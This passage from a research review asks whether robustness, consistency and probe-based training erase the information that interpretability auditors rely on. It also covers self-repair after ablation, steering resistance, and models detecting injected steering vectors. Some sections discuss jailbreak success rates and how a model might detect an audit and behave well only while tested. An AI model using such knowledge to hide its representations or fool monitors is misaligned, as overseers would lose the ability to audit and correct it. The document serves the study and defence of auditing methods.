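In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi then trained a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on a billion more tokens, once normally and once with adversarial disturbances to its token vectors, keeping everything else the same. A disturbance a tenth as long as an average token vector cut the normally trained model's typical probability for the correct next token to about a fifth, but cut the adversarially trained model's only to about 70%.

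The task was to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and both models were over 99% accurate. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It needed 1,196 features for the adversarial model's states on this task and 1,612 for the normal model's. It also reconstructed the adversarial model's states slightly better.

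Elimadi also measured how many of the 32,491 connections between components it took to reproduce the behaviour. For a set of k connections,

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupt)]

where Y is the model's preference for the right name. In the corrupt run, every connection carries its value from a prompt with the names swapped. In the circuit run, the chosen k connections get their clean values back. Reaching 95% took 16,000 connections in the normal model and 2,000 in the adversarial one. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 70% the normal model needed fewer.

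The eightfold gap depends on where the curves happen to cross 95%. The adversarial model reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000, while the normal model reached 89% and 90%. The advantage is real, and it recurred in all the adversarial models that passed the robustness checks and with a second body of text. But it is better described as a lead of a few percentage points than as a circuit one eighth the size.

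The model did worse on another task, in which it is given the year something began and should favour later years for its end. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Elimadi did not check whether the information had disappeared or the model had stopped using it, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 lost features in the way the artificial network did.

### Causal tracing after noise training

No published study appears to have traced the same model before and after noise training, so the toy network's prediction of a fainter trace remains untested.

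Elimadi's circuit results are the closest evidence, since they also measure how much of an answer returns when clean values replace corrupted ones. But the corruption there is a swap of names, and training a model against small disturbances gives it no reason to ignore such a swap. The formula for F also divides by the total damage, so F would not show whether the trace had faded uniformly.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a weaker hint of blurring. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in missing tokens, so they train on damaged text from the start. Under the usual tracing noise, their strongest effects appeared in the same place as in ordinary models, at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, but were much weaker. For the facts each model was most confident about, the normalised peaks were 31 and 53 in two diffusion models and 77 and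 86 in two ordinary ones. However, masking differs from noise, and these models also read text differently from ordinary ones, so the training may not be the cause.

In the same comparison, all four models had a higher peak for facts they predicted with more confidence. If noise training made a model less confident, that alone would weaken its trace, so a before-and-after test should compare facts with similar clean scores.

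NEFTune would make the test easy to run, because it adds noise in the same place as a causal trace. Someone could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, one with noise and one without, then trace each copy with both noise and swapped subjects. At α = 5, however, the traces may not differ between the copies. NEFTune's noise on long texts is weaker than the noise that Meng and colleagues found too weak for tracing, so training with it may add very little to the model's existing tolerance.

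## Do penalties for keeping hidden states constant erase information?

Noise training and latent adversarial training disturb a model's hidden states but score only its output, so a model can do well while its hidden states keep everything a probe could read. Other methods penalise differences in the hidden states themselves. The developer picks two situations that should produce similar hidden states and trains the model until they do. This threatens auditing more directly, because it penalises whatever distinguishes the two situations, which may be what an auditor wants to read.

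### Matching a wrapped prompt to a clean one

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training to stop irrelevant text from swaying a model. A model may know what 2 + 2 is but answer wrongly once the user mentions that a maths expert prefers another answer. It may refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request arrives inside a role-play. Irpan and colleagues call the bare request the clean prompt, and the version with an opinion or a jailbreak added the wrapped prompt. Training has four steps:

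1. Choose pairs in which the model handles the clean prompt well. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.
2. Run the original model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states at every layer.
3. Run the current model on the wrapped prompt.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the wrapped hidden states closer to the saved ones.

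The loss is a squared distance:

loss = average over t and l of ‖h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − h(θ₀, t, l, clean)‖²

Here t is the token position, l is the layer, θ is the current weights, and θ₀ is the original weights. The target comes from θ₀, so it stays fixed, and the model cannot lower the loss by changing how it represents the clean prompt.

The average covers only the matching suffix, the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the user's opinion comes before the question, the suffix is the whole question. If a jailbreak also adds text at the end, the suffix may be only the marker that closes the prompt. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every position, but the model's behaviour diverged.

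An experiment on Gemma 2 2B gave a reason to expect the method to work. Overwriting the hidden states of wrapped prompts with those of the clean prompts, at every layer and position, raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Overwriting only layer 20 raised it to 65%. The training aims to make the weights produce the clean prompts' states without any overwriting.

### How well the matching works

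Irpan and colleagues compared this method with output-level consistency training, which fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the reply it gave to the clean one. In the table, "hidden" means activation consistency training and "output" means the output-level method. They added jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: before | Hidden | Output | ClearHarm attack success: before | Hidden | Output |
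|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Matching hidden states reduced sycophancy about as much as output training did, but it stopped far fewer jailbreaks. It also had milder side effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally answered 98.1% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 95.2% after matching hidden states and 73.1% after output training.

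The most interesting result for an auditor comes from Gemma 3 4B. The two methods made it almost equally resistant to sycophancy, but the distance between its clean and wrapped hidden states grew during output training. A model can therefore learn to ignore a wrapper while representing it at least as distinctly as before, and a probe may recover much more information from one model than from another that behaves similarly.

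*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two other parts of the network. The MLP version compares how strongly the MLP neurons fire on the two prompts, using one minus cosine similarity. The attention version compares attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one. Both versions train only low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, and the target comes from the same model with the adapters switched off.

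Before training, the five models picked wrong answers more often when the user suggested them. On average, 1.9% of this effect remained after attention matching, 4% after hidden-state matching, 19% after MLP matching and 78% after output training. The three internal methods helped much less on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The models averaged 90% before training and still scored 80 to 84% afterward. Since they still reacted to other kinds of flattery, they must still have represented them somewhere.

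The results on jailbreaks were less consistent. Attention matching lowered average attack success on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on one small Qwen model that had refused nearly everything. With output training, attack success on Gemma 3 27B went from 49% to 51%, although Irpan and colleagues had cut it to 11.0% on that model with the same method. The teams used different jailbreaks and training data, so neither team's ranking of the methods is firmly established.

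Internal matching was also poorly suited to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. A token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to it, so the prompt's hidden states are the same with and without the prefill, and there is no difference there for the loss to reduce.

### What a probe for manipulation may lose

If wrapped and clean prompts produce similar hidden states, a probe should be less able to detect manipulation. Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues tested this prediction by probing for the wrapper after training, and no one else appears to have published such a test.

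In a simple model, the hidden state at a shared token is h = c + mg, where c depends on the question, m is 1 for a wrapped prompt and 0 for a clean one, and g is the shift the wrapper causes. The loss is then ‖g‖². If c is normally distributed along g with standard deviation σ, the means for the two kinds of prompt are d = ‖g‖/σ standard deviations apart. When ‖g‖ = 3σ, the earlier formula, AUC = Φ(d/√2), gives 0.98 for a probe that reads along g. If training cuts the loss to a hundredth of its value, ‖g‖ falls to 0.3σ and that probe's AUC falls to 0.58. But if the shift has even a small component in a direction where c hardly varies between questions, a refit probe can give that component a large weight and still separate the prompts. A low loss therefore doesn't prove erasure, and testing for erasure requires a refit probe.

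The penalty is more certain to cause problems for a re-estimated steering vector. For manipulation, this vector would be the difference between the mean hidden states on wrapped and clean prompts. The squared length of an average difference is never more than the average squared difference, which the loss minimises. If the clean states have stayed near their original values, the new vector will therefore be short and may consist largely of noise. A vector estimated before training could still work, because the loss does not train later layers to ignore it.

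The position of the probe also matters. Duan's probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which always belongs to the matching suffix. A probe on the wrapper's own tokens or on the reply should lose much less, because those tokens are outside the suffix. The loss doesn't act on reply tokens, although it could still affect them indirectly. In experiments on models without consistency training, Gautam and colleagues gave a model one jailbreak prompt 100 times and labelled each reply as compliance or refusal. Probes on the first ten tokens of the reply predicted the outcome well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

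Attention matching could remove information about the wrapper from the shared tokens more thoroughly, because the wrapper's words can influence later tokens only through attention. If every head gave the wrapper zero weight, the shared tokens would hold no information about it except the change in their positions. Trained models are unlikely to match attention that closely.

The closest existing test comes from computer vision. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) describes SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The loss acts on the output of a small extra network called the projection head. After training, the researchers fitted new classifiers to detect which alteration had been applied to an image.

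The classifiers identified an image's rotation 25.6% of the time from the head's output, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 67.6% of the time from the layer just before the head. For added noise, where guessing gives 50%, the figures were 59.6% and 99.5%. Training for invariance had therefore removed most of this information from the head's output, where the loss acted, but left much of it one layer earlier. Some colour information remained even in the head's output. The classifiers could tell colour from greyscale images 97.4% of the time, against 80% for guessing, although SimCLR trains the network to ignore changes of colour. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical account in which the head absorbs invariances that would otherwise damage useful features in the layers below.

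Activation consistency training applies its loss to every layer, so it has no protected layer of this kind. The training is also much lighter. SimCLR trains a network from scratch, whereas Irpan and colleagues briefly fine-tuned finished models, changed only their attention weights and multiplied the loss by 0.0001. The vision result makes the prediction plausible but is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

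### A reconstruction that drops content

The clearest report of erasure involves a penalty with a different target. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied natural language autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a text description of it. A developer who wants more faithful explanations might train the model itself to have hidden states that are easier to rebuild. Dingeto tried this by penalising the distance between a hidden state and its reconstruction.

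The models were small transformers, with eight layers and hidden states of 256 numbers, trained from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story was a template filled with details such as a name, a place and an object. Dingeto therefore knew which details had appeared before a given token, and could check whether a probe recovered them from that token's hidden state.

At every tested strength and in all three runs, the penalty removed details that probes had been able to read. Refit probes also lost accuracy, so the loss was not due to drift. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss.

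To see why this happens, suppose a hidden state holds two values, a and b, and the reconstruction recovers only a. The reconstruction of (a, b) is then (a, 0), and the penalty with strength λ is

λ‖(a, b) − (a, 0)‖² = λb²

The model can reduce the penalty from b only by making b smaller, because changing b can't improve the reconstruction. If nothing else in training depends on b at this site, the best value is zero for any λ above zero. The same is true of every direction that the reconstruction misses. Explanations in text can miss a great deal. In one set of Dingeto's stories, probes recovered some details 55 to 72% of the time, while the explanations stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time.

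The outcome changes if the model's predictions depend on b. Suppose they are best when b equals a signal s, at a cost of (b − s)² for missing it. The total cost is smallest at

b = s/(1 + λ)

At λ = 10 the signal is eleven times smaller but still present, and a refit probe could read it if little else varied in that direction. The unchanged perplexity suggests that Dingeto's models could predict text equally well without the lost details at that site. Those details may have been unnecessary for prediction, or attention may have retrieved them from earlier tokens.

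The target also depends on the model being trained. When the model stops representing something, the reconstruction loses it too, so nothing leads the model to represent it again. Dingeto compares this to a known failure in self-supervised vision, where a network trained only to make two outputs agree can succeed by giving the same output for every input.

In a separate experiment, Dingeto found the same repairable drift as Duan. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all three runs, and probes transferred between models trained from different random seeds failed in all six pairs. A linear map fitted without labels on about 7,000 pairs of matching hidden states restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. After the collapse, no such map could help, because newly trained probes failed too.

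The evidence for the collapse is limited in some respects. Dingeto reports no probe accuracies for the collapsed models, so it is unclear how much information they lost. The penalty strengths run from 0 to 10, and 0 applies no penalty, so "every tested strength" can only mean those above 0. No one has reported the same collapse in a full-sized language model.

### Hiding from one classifier

Training a network to defeat a classifier seems a more direct way to erase a property, but it can leave more behind. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to stop small text networks from encoding the race, gender or age of people who wrote tweets. The main task was to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to read the attribute from the network's internal vector, and the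 network learned to make it fail:

network's loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary kept learning throughout training. Afterwards, Elazar and Goldberg froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary. On the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the new classifier reached 56.0%. The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on each task, where guessing gives 50%.

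| Main task | Attribute | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary therefore removed some of the information, but much less than its own score suggested. Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once lowered the first figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. A single, much wider adversary left age easier to read, at 60.2%, than using no adversary.

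A network can fool an adversary by moving the signal. If the adversary reads the first of two hidden values, the network can write the attribute into the second, so that the adversary's accuracy falls to chance while a new classifier recovers the attribute completely. In practice the adversary also keeps training, and how much of the attribute survives depends on whether it adapts quickly enough. Elazar and Goldberg didn't track where the signal went, so their results don't show how much of the leak came from the network moving it. They did find that the tweets new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words. Those words may have appeared too few times in training for the network to lose their association with one group.

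A leak this large isn't inevitable. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports less leakage than with earlier methods on eight datasets and proves that, under certain conditions, its training should leave none. Its plots also show male and female biographies mixing together after training, but a two-dimensional plot may not show a difference that a probe would find in the full hidden state.

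### Erased or only moved

Information can move only to where the penalty doesn't apply. An adversary penalises the directions it currently reads, so information can move to the many other directions in a hidden state. A squared distance covers every direction at a site, so rotating a signal doesn't lower the penalty. The information can then survive only at sites the penalty doesn't reach, such as the layer before SimCLR's head or the wrapper's own tokens. The choice of distance also matters because the cosine in MLP matching ignores the length of a vector, so it doesn't penalise a difference in length alone.

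The information that survives at the penalised site depends on the penalty's target. Activation consistency training targets the original model's hidden states for the clean prompt, which contain whatever the model represented about the request itself. The loss preserves that content and penalises only the trace of the wrapper. This could help some monitors. A probe for harmful requests fitted on clean prompts should work better on jailbroken ones once their hidden states are similar. Dingeto's penalty has no comparable target that preserves information, and the remedy in the same paper supplies one by using outside labels to train the model to keep chosen facts readable.

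The rest of the training objective then determines how far a penalised signal shrinks. It helps preserve information that the model needs for its output at that site, as it did with b above, but not information the model doesn't need there. Auditors may want to read exactly the information that the model doesn't need. For example, consistency training teaches the model not to act on whether a user is trying to manipulate it, so the task does little to preserve a record of this at the tokens where the loss applies.

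Gemma 3 4B would suit a test of this prediction, because the two kinds of consistency training made it about equally resistant to sycophancy. A researcher could train one copy with each method and a third on the clean prompts and replies alone, then refit probes for the wrapper on each copy at the last prompt token, at the wrapper's own tokens and early in the reply. If activation matching erases information about the wrapper at the tokens where the matching is applied, the probe at the last prompt token should fail only in the copy trained with that method, and the probe at the wrapper's tokens should still work in all three.

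## Can models notice or counteract interventions?

The changes described so far come from training that disturbs hidden states or penalises differences between them. Ordinary language models also compensate for some interventions, although no one trained them to. An auditor needs to know how much they do this, because a model that partly withstands ablation may never have been trained to do so.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

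McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They first measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer (its raw score, before conversion to a probability). Then they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, though it would be expected to fall by at least that much because later layers also lose an input.

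Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, reduced it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. When middle layers were ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, an auditor who ablates a layer that directly adds 2 logits would see a drop of only 0.6.

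Earlier researchers suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs despite being trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favors backup components, but they did not test this.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two responses on a simpler task. The model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated ten attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that copy the right name to the output. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name but now suppressed it less, 0.51 came from other components, and the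 remainder came from the rescaling of the final hidden state.

The amount of repair also varied with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from six Pythia models, the smallest (410 million parameters) restored all of it, while the largest (12 billion) restored only about a quarter. They tested only one task with templated sentences, but the result means an auditor can't use one model's normal level of repair as the baseline for a model of a different size.

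### Repair, or a counterweight that was always there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair comes from a later component that always opposes the signal, rather than from a new response to the ablation. On their account, ablating the signal only removes what that component was opposing.

They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set their activation to a chosen point between its values on the two statements:

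a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the other statement's value minus the current statement's. At λ = 1 the neuron is undisturbed, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has the other statement's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

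E(r, λ) = own(r) + γ(r)λ

The slope γ shows how the component responds to the core signal. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over true and false statements, the fit is roughly −0.22 − 0.73λ. Its contribution is −0.95 in the undisturbed model and −0.22 when the core signal is removed, so it counts against the right answer in both cases, but less after the ablation. An auditor who looked only at the change, a rise of 0.73, might wrongly conclude that the neuron compensates for the ablation.

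Of 81 later directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for whole networks.

The evidence against a backup that switches on is that the response looks smooth. Such a backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1. These lines predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Curves through the same three points predicted them better, so the response is smooth but not exactly straight. However, the fits used averages over hundreds of statements,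 which could look just as smooth if a backup switched on at a different level for each statement.

### What the two accounts predict

Suppose a primary head adds a signal of 1 to the right answer, and an auditor reduces that signal to one half and then to zero. The table compares three possible later components to show which experiments can tell the accounts apart.

| Later component | Its contribution at signal 1, ½, 0 | Total output at signal 1, ½, 0 |
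|---|---|---|
| Opposing counterweight | −0.4, −0.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| Gradual backup | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Backup with a switch | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.5, 0.4 |

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these cases, because removing the whole signal lowers the output by 0.6 in all of them. Freezing the later component at its original contribution during the ablation doesn't help either, because the output then falls by 1 in every case. Halving the signal identifies the switch, because the output falls by 0.5 instead of 0.3. To separate the counterweight from the backups, the auditor has to ablate the later component twice, once with the signal present and once with it removed. Removing the signal reduces the effect of ablating the counterweight from 0.4 to zero, and increases the effect of ablating either backup from zero to 0.4.

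In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this last test on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They ranked all the other heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the main heads were gone. This ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with at most 0.665 for rankings based on the intact model. Ablating other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are removed.

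These heads supported the right name from the start, whereas a counterweight would ordinarily oppose it. But Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its negative slope, and the gradual backup in the table also has a negative slope. Seven of the ten heads they tested in GPT-2 Small followed a line with a negative slope, including five of the seven that earlier researchers had labelled backups. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head already known to suppress the predicted name. Gong and colleagues also found that removing more of the main heads made the backups respond more, which fits a gradual response. The remaining disagreement is over whether some components are inactive until an ablation activates them, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule this out.

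Because of backups, an auditor who ablates one component at a time will underestimate the importance of both the component and its backup. In GPT-2 Small, removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Under the counterweight account, the size of an intervention also matters. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. On the false statement, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = 4, which strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the signal in both cases.

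The accounts also predict different results for causal tracing, which restores a clean hidden state in a run with a noised input. With the opposing counterweight, restoring the primary signal recovers 0.6, the same amount that ablation removes. A backup that draws on the same noised words may contribute nothing useful, in which case restoring the primary signal recovers the full 1. Tracing would then estimate the primary head's importance better than ablation does. If the backup draws on words that were not noised, both methods give 0.6.

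Training could also produce invariance by strengthening counterweights, without weakening the signal. If a later component's slope grew until it cancelled the signal completely, steering would not change the output, even though the direct path from the steered state was as strong as before. An auditor could check for this by steering while holding later components at their unsteered values and seeing whether the effect returns.

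### Answers that return to the topic

Self-repair happens within the computation of a single token. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a slower recovery, visible in the text, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering was still on.

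Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and produced a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Only one large model was tested, so the difference may not be due to size, and the measure misses any recovery that the model doesn't state explicitly.

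McKenzie and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Ablating all 26 (setting them to zero) cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. But about half of the 26 were more active when the answer was on topic, and ablating either half helped suppress recovery, so the features do not simply detect off-topic text.

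Much of the effect seems to come from the model reading what it has written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer, the copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes the correction harder.

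The reason continuations improve after the restart is less clear. Under steering, they scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the model might be counteracting the vector internally.

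A prompt can make restarts much more common. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the restart rate to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share that improved the answer stayed the same. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer the model during this training, so it could not learn to answer well despite the steering vector.

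Recovery at these rates is a minor problem for most audits. The experiment also used concrete concepts, such as travel descriptions of Hawaii, which made recovery easier because models have more trouble recognising abstract concepts as out of place. Auditors usually steer along abstract directions, such as refusal or the sense of being tested, which can change an answer without taking it off topic.

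### Learning to report a vector

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to detect steering, using low-rank adapters and 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, they added a concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network, and trained the model to name the concept. Other examples contained random noise, no vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept.

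On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected only 43.3% of injections. None of the models reported an injection on prompts that had none.

Rivera and Africa give a simple statistical reason why this is learnable. If hidden states vary between prompts with covariance Σ, the strength of the evidence for an added vector αv is

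signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

A vector is easier to detect when it is long and when it points in a direction where hidden states normally vary little. Detection in Gemma 2 9B rose with strength, from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. The training taught Gemma to detect a family of vectors rather than tampering in general. Gemma detected most vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those from the training method, but missed at least 91% of vectors from methods that gave very different directions, even at the same length.

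Training models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, before and after detection training. Every model gave the targeted wrong answer more often after training, with increases of 4.3 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 25.4 in Gemma 2 9B. Some of this increase is misleading, because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as the targeted answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent.

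Detection training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% before any steering. With the strongest steering towards compliance, the original model complied with 19% of the requests and the trained model with 55%. Steering added 18 points to the original model's rate and 32 to the trained model's, so the trained model's higher starting rate doesn't account for the whole gap.

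The extra susceptibility may still come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to detect injections. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0% after fine-tuning. Rivera and Africa compared each model with its original version, but not with a copy fine-tuned on similar data without injections, so we can't tell from their results how much of the extra susceptibility comes from learning to detect.

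There is also reason to expect that this training won't make a model resist interventions, because it rewards the model for letting the vector change its output. The right answer to the detection question depends on whether the vector is there and what it encodes. Rivera and Africa found that in Gemma, the effects of the added vectors turned towards a shared direction as they passed through later layers, and that this direction leads to a report of detection. The training didn't require the model to use that direction to cancel the vector's other effects. Amplification steering, by contrast, rewarded models for giving the desired answers despite the vector, and it made them harder to steer.

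Training could in principle teach a model both to notice an intervention and to counteract it. In the toy network with one hidden value, suppose the signal is −1 or 1 and the developer adds a vector of 3 in half of the examples. The hidden value is then −1 or 1 without the vector and 2 or 4 with it. A network with a nonlinear output could learn the right answer for all four values, which amounts to subtracting the vector only when it is present. An auditor who steers a signal of −1 by 3 would see no change, but steering by 2 would move the hidden value to 1 and flip the answer. A dose-response curve in which weak steering changes the answer but steering at the training strength doesn't would therefore suggest this kind of conditional correction. Neither Rivera and Africa nor McKenzie and colleagues trained a model this way.

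### Why detection matters without resistance

Detection matters most when an auditor uses a steering vector to suppress a model's representation of being tested, hoping to see its ordinary behaviour. A model that detects the vector has new evidence that it is being tested, because ordinary users of a hosted model can't alter its hidden states. It could then behave well for that reason, and the auditor would mistake this for its ordinary behaviour, even though the vector suppressed the representation as intended.

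Asking the model whether it detects anything is a poor safeguard. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in its context. Its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, but that signal weakened towards the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers had not trained the model to detect injections, so an auditor can't assume that only specially trained models can detect them.

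A model may also say "yes" because steering makes it more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say that it had detected an injected thought, but increased "yes" answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater by just as much. This explanation fits Rivera and Africa's results less well, because their trained models usually named the right concept, and Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length.

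*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that two larger models could tell steered runs from normal ones better than chance, but could not reliably tell steering from a manipulated prompt. This is evidence against the idea that the models have special access to their hidden states. But it does little to reassure auditors, because a vague sign that something is unusual may be enough to change a model's behavior.

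The models in these experiments reported steering when asked, but the experiments do not show a model using that information unprompted to change its behaviour during an audit. Testing this would require two versions of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, one trained to detect steering and one not, and a steering vector that removes the ordinary signs of a test. If the vector reveals the bad behaviour in the version without detection training and in a control given the same amount of other fine-tuning, but not in the version trained to detect steering, that version's detection of the steering would be the likely reason.

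## What survives when a probe is part of the training objective?

Some developers add a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty to the training loss, so that the loss falls when the probe's score falls. Noise training, latent adversarial training and consistency training have no probe in the loss. Elazar and Goldberg also trained against a classifier, but they wanted to make an attribute unreadable, whereas these developers want better behaviour and would like the property to stay readable. Optimising against a fixed probe risks changing its score without changing the behaviour.

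### A loss made of probe scores

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this danger in detail on three open-weight chat models. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no refusal training, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had ablated the refusal direction both complied with harmful requests from the start. The third model, Qwen3-14B, often lied under pressure, and the aim was to make it more honest.

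Each training step had four parts:

1. The current model wrote replies to 16 prompts, half of which invited harm or a lie.
2. One or more probes scored the hidden state at every token of each reply.
3. Training adjusted low-rank adapters to lower those scores.
4. The researchers either left the probes frozen or fitted them further on the updated model's hidden states.

To fit the harmfulness probes, they used a fixed set of labelled text from a public dataset, with 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. The model read these replies but had not written them. The loss was

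loss = average over t of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·KL(original ‖ trained)

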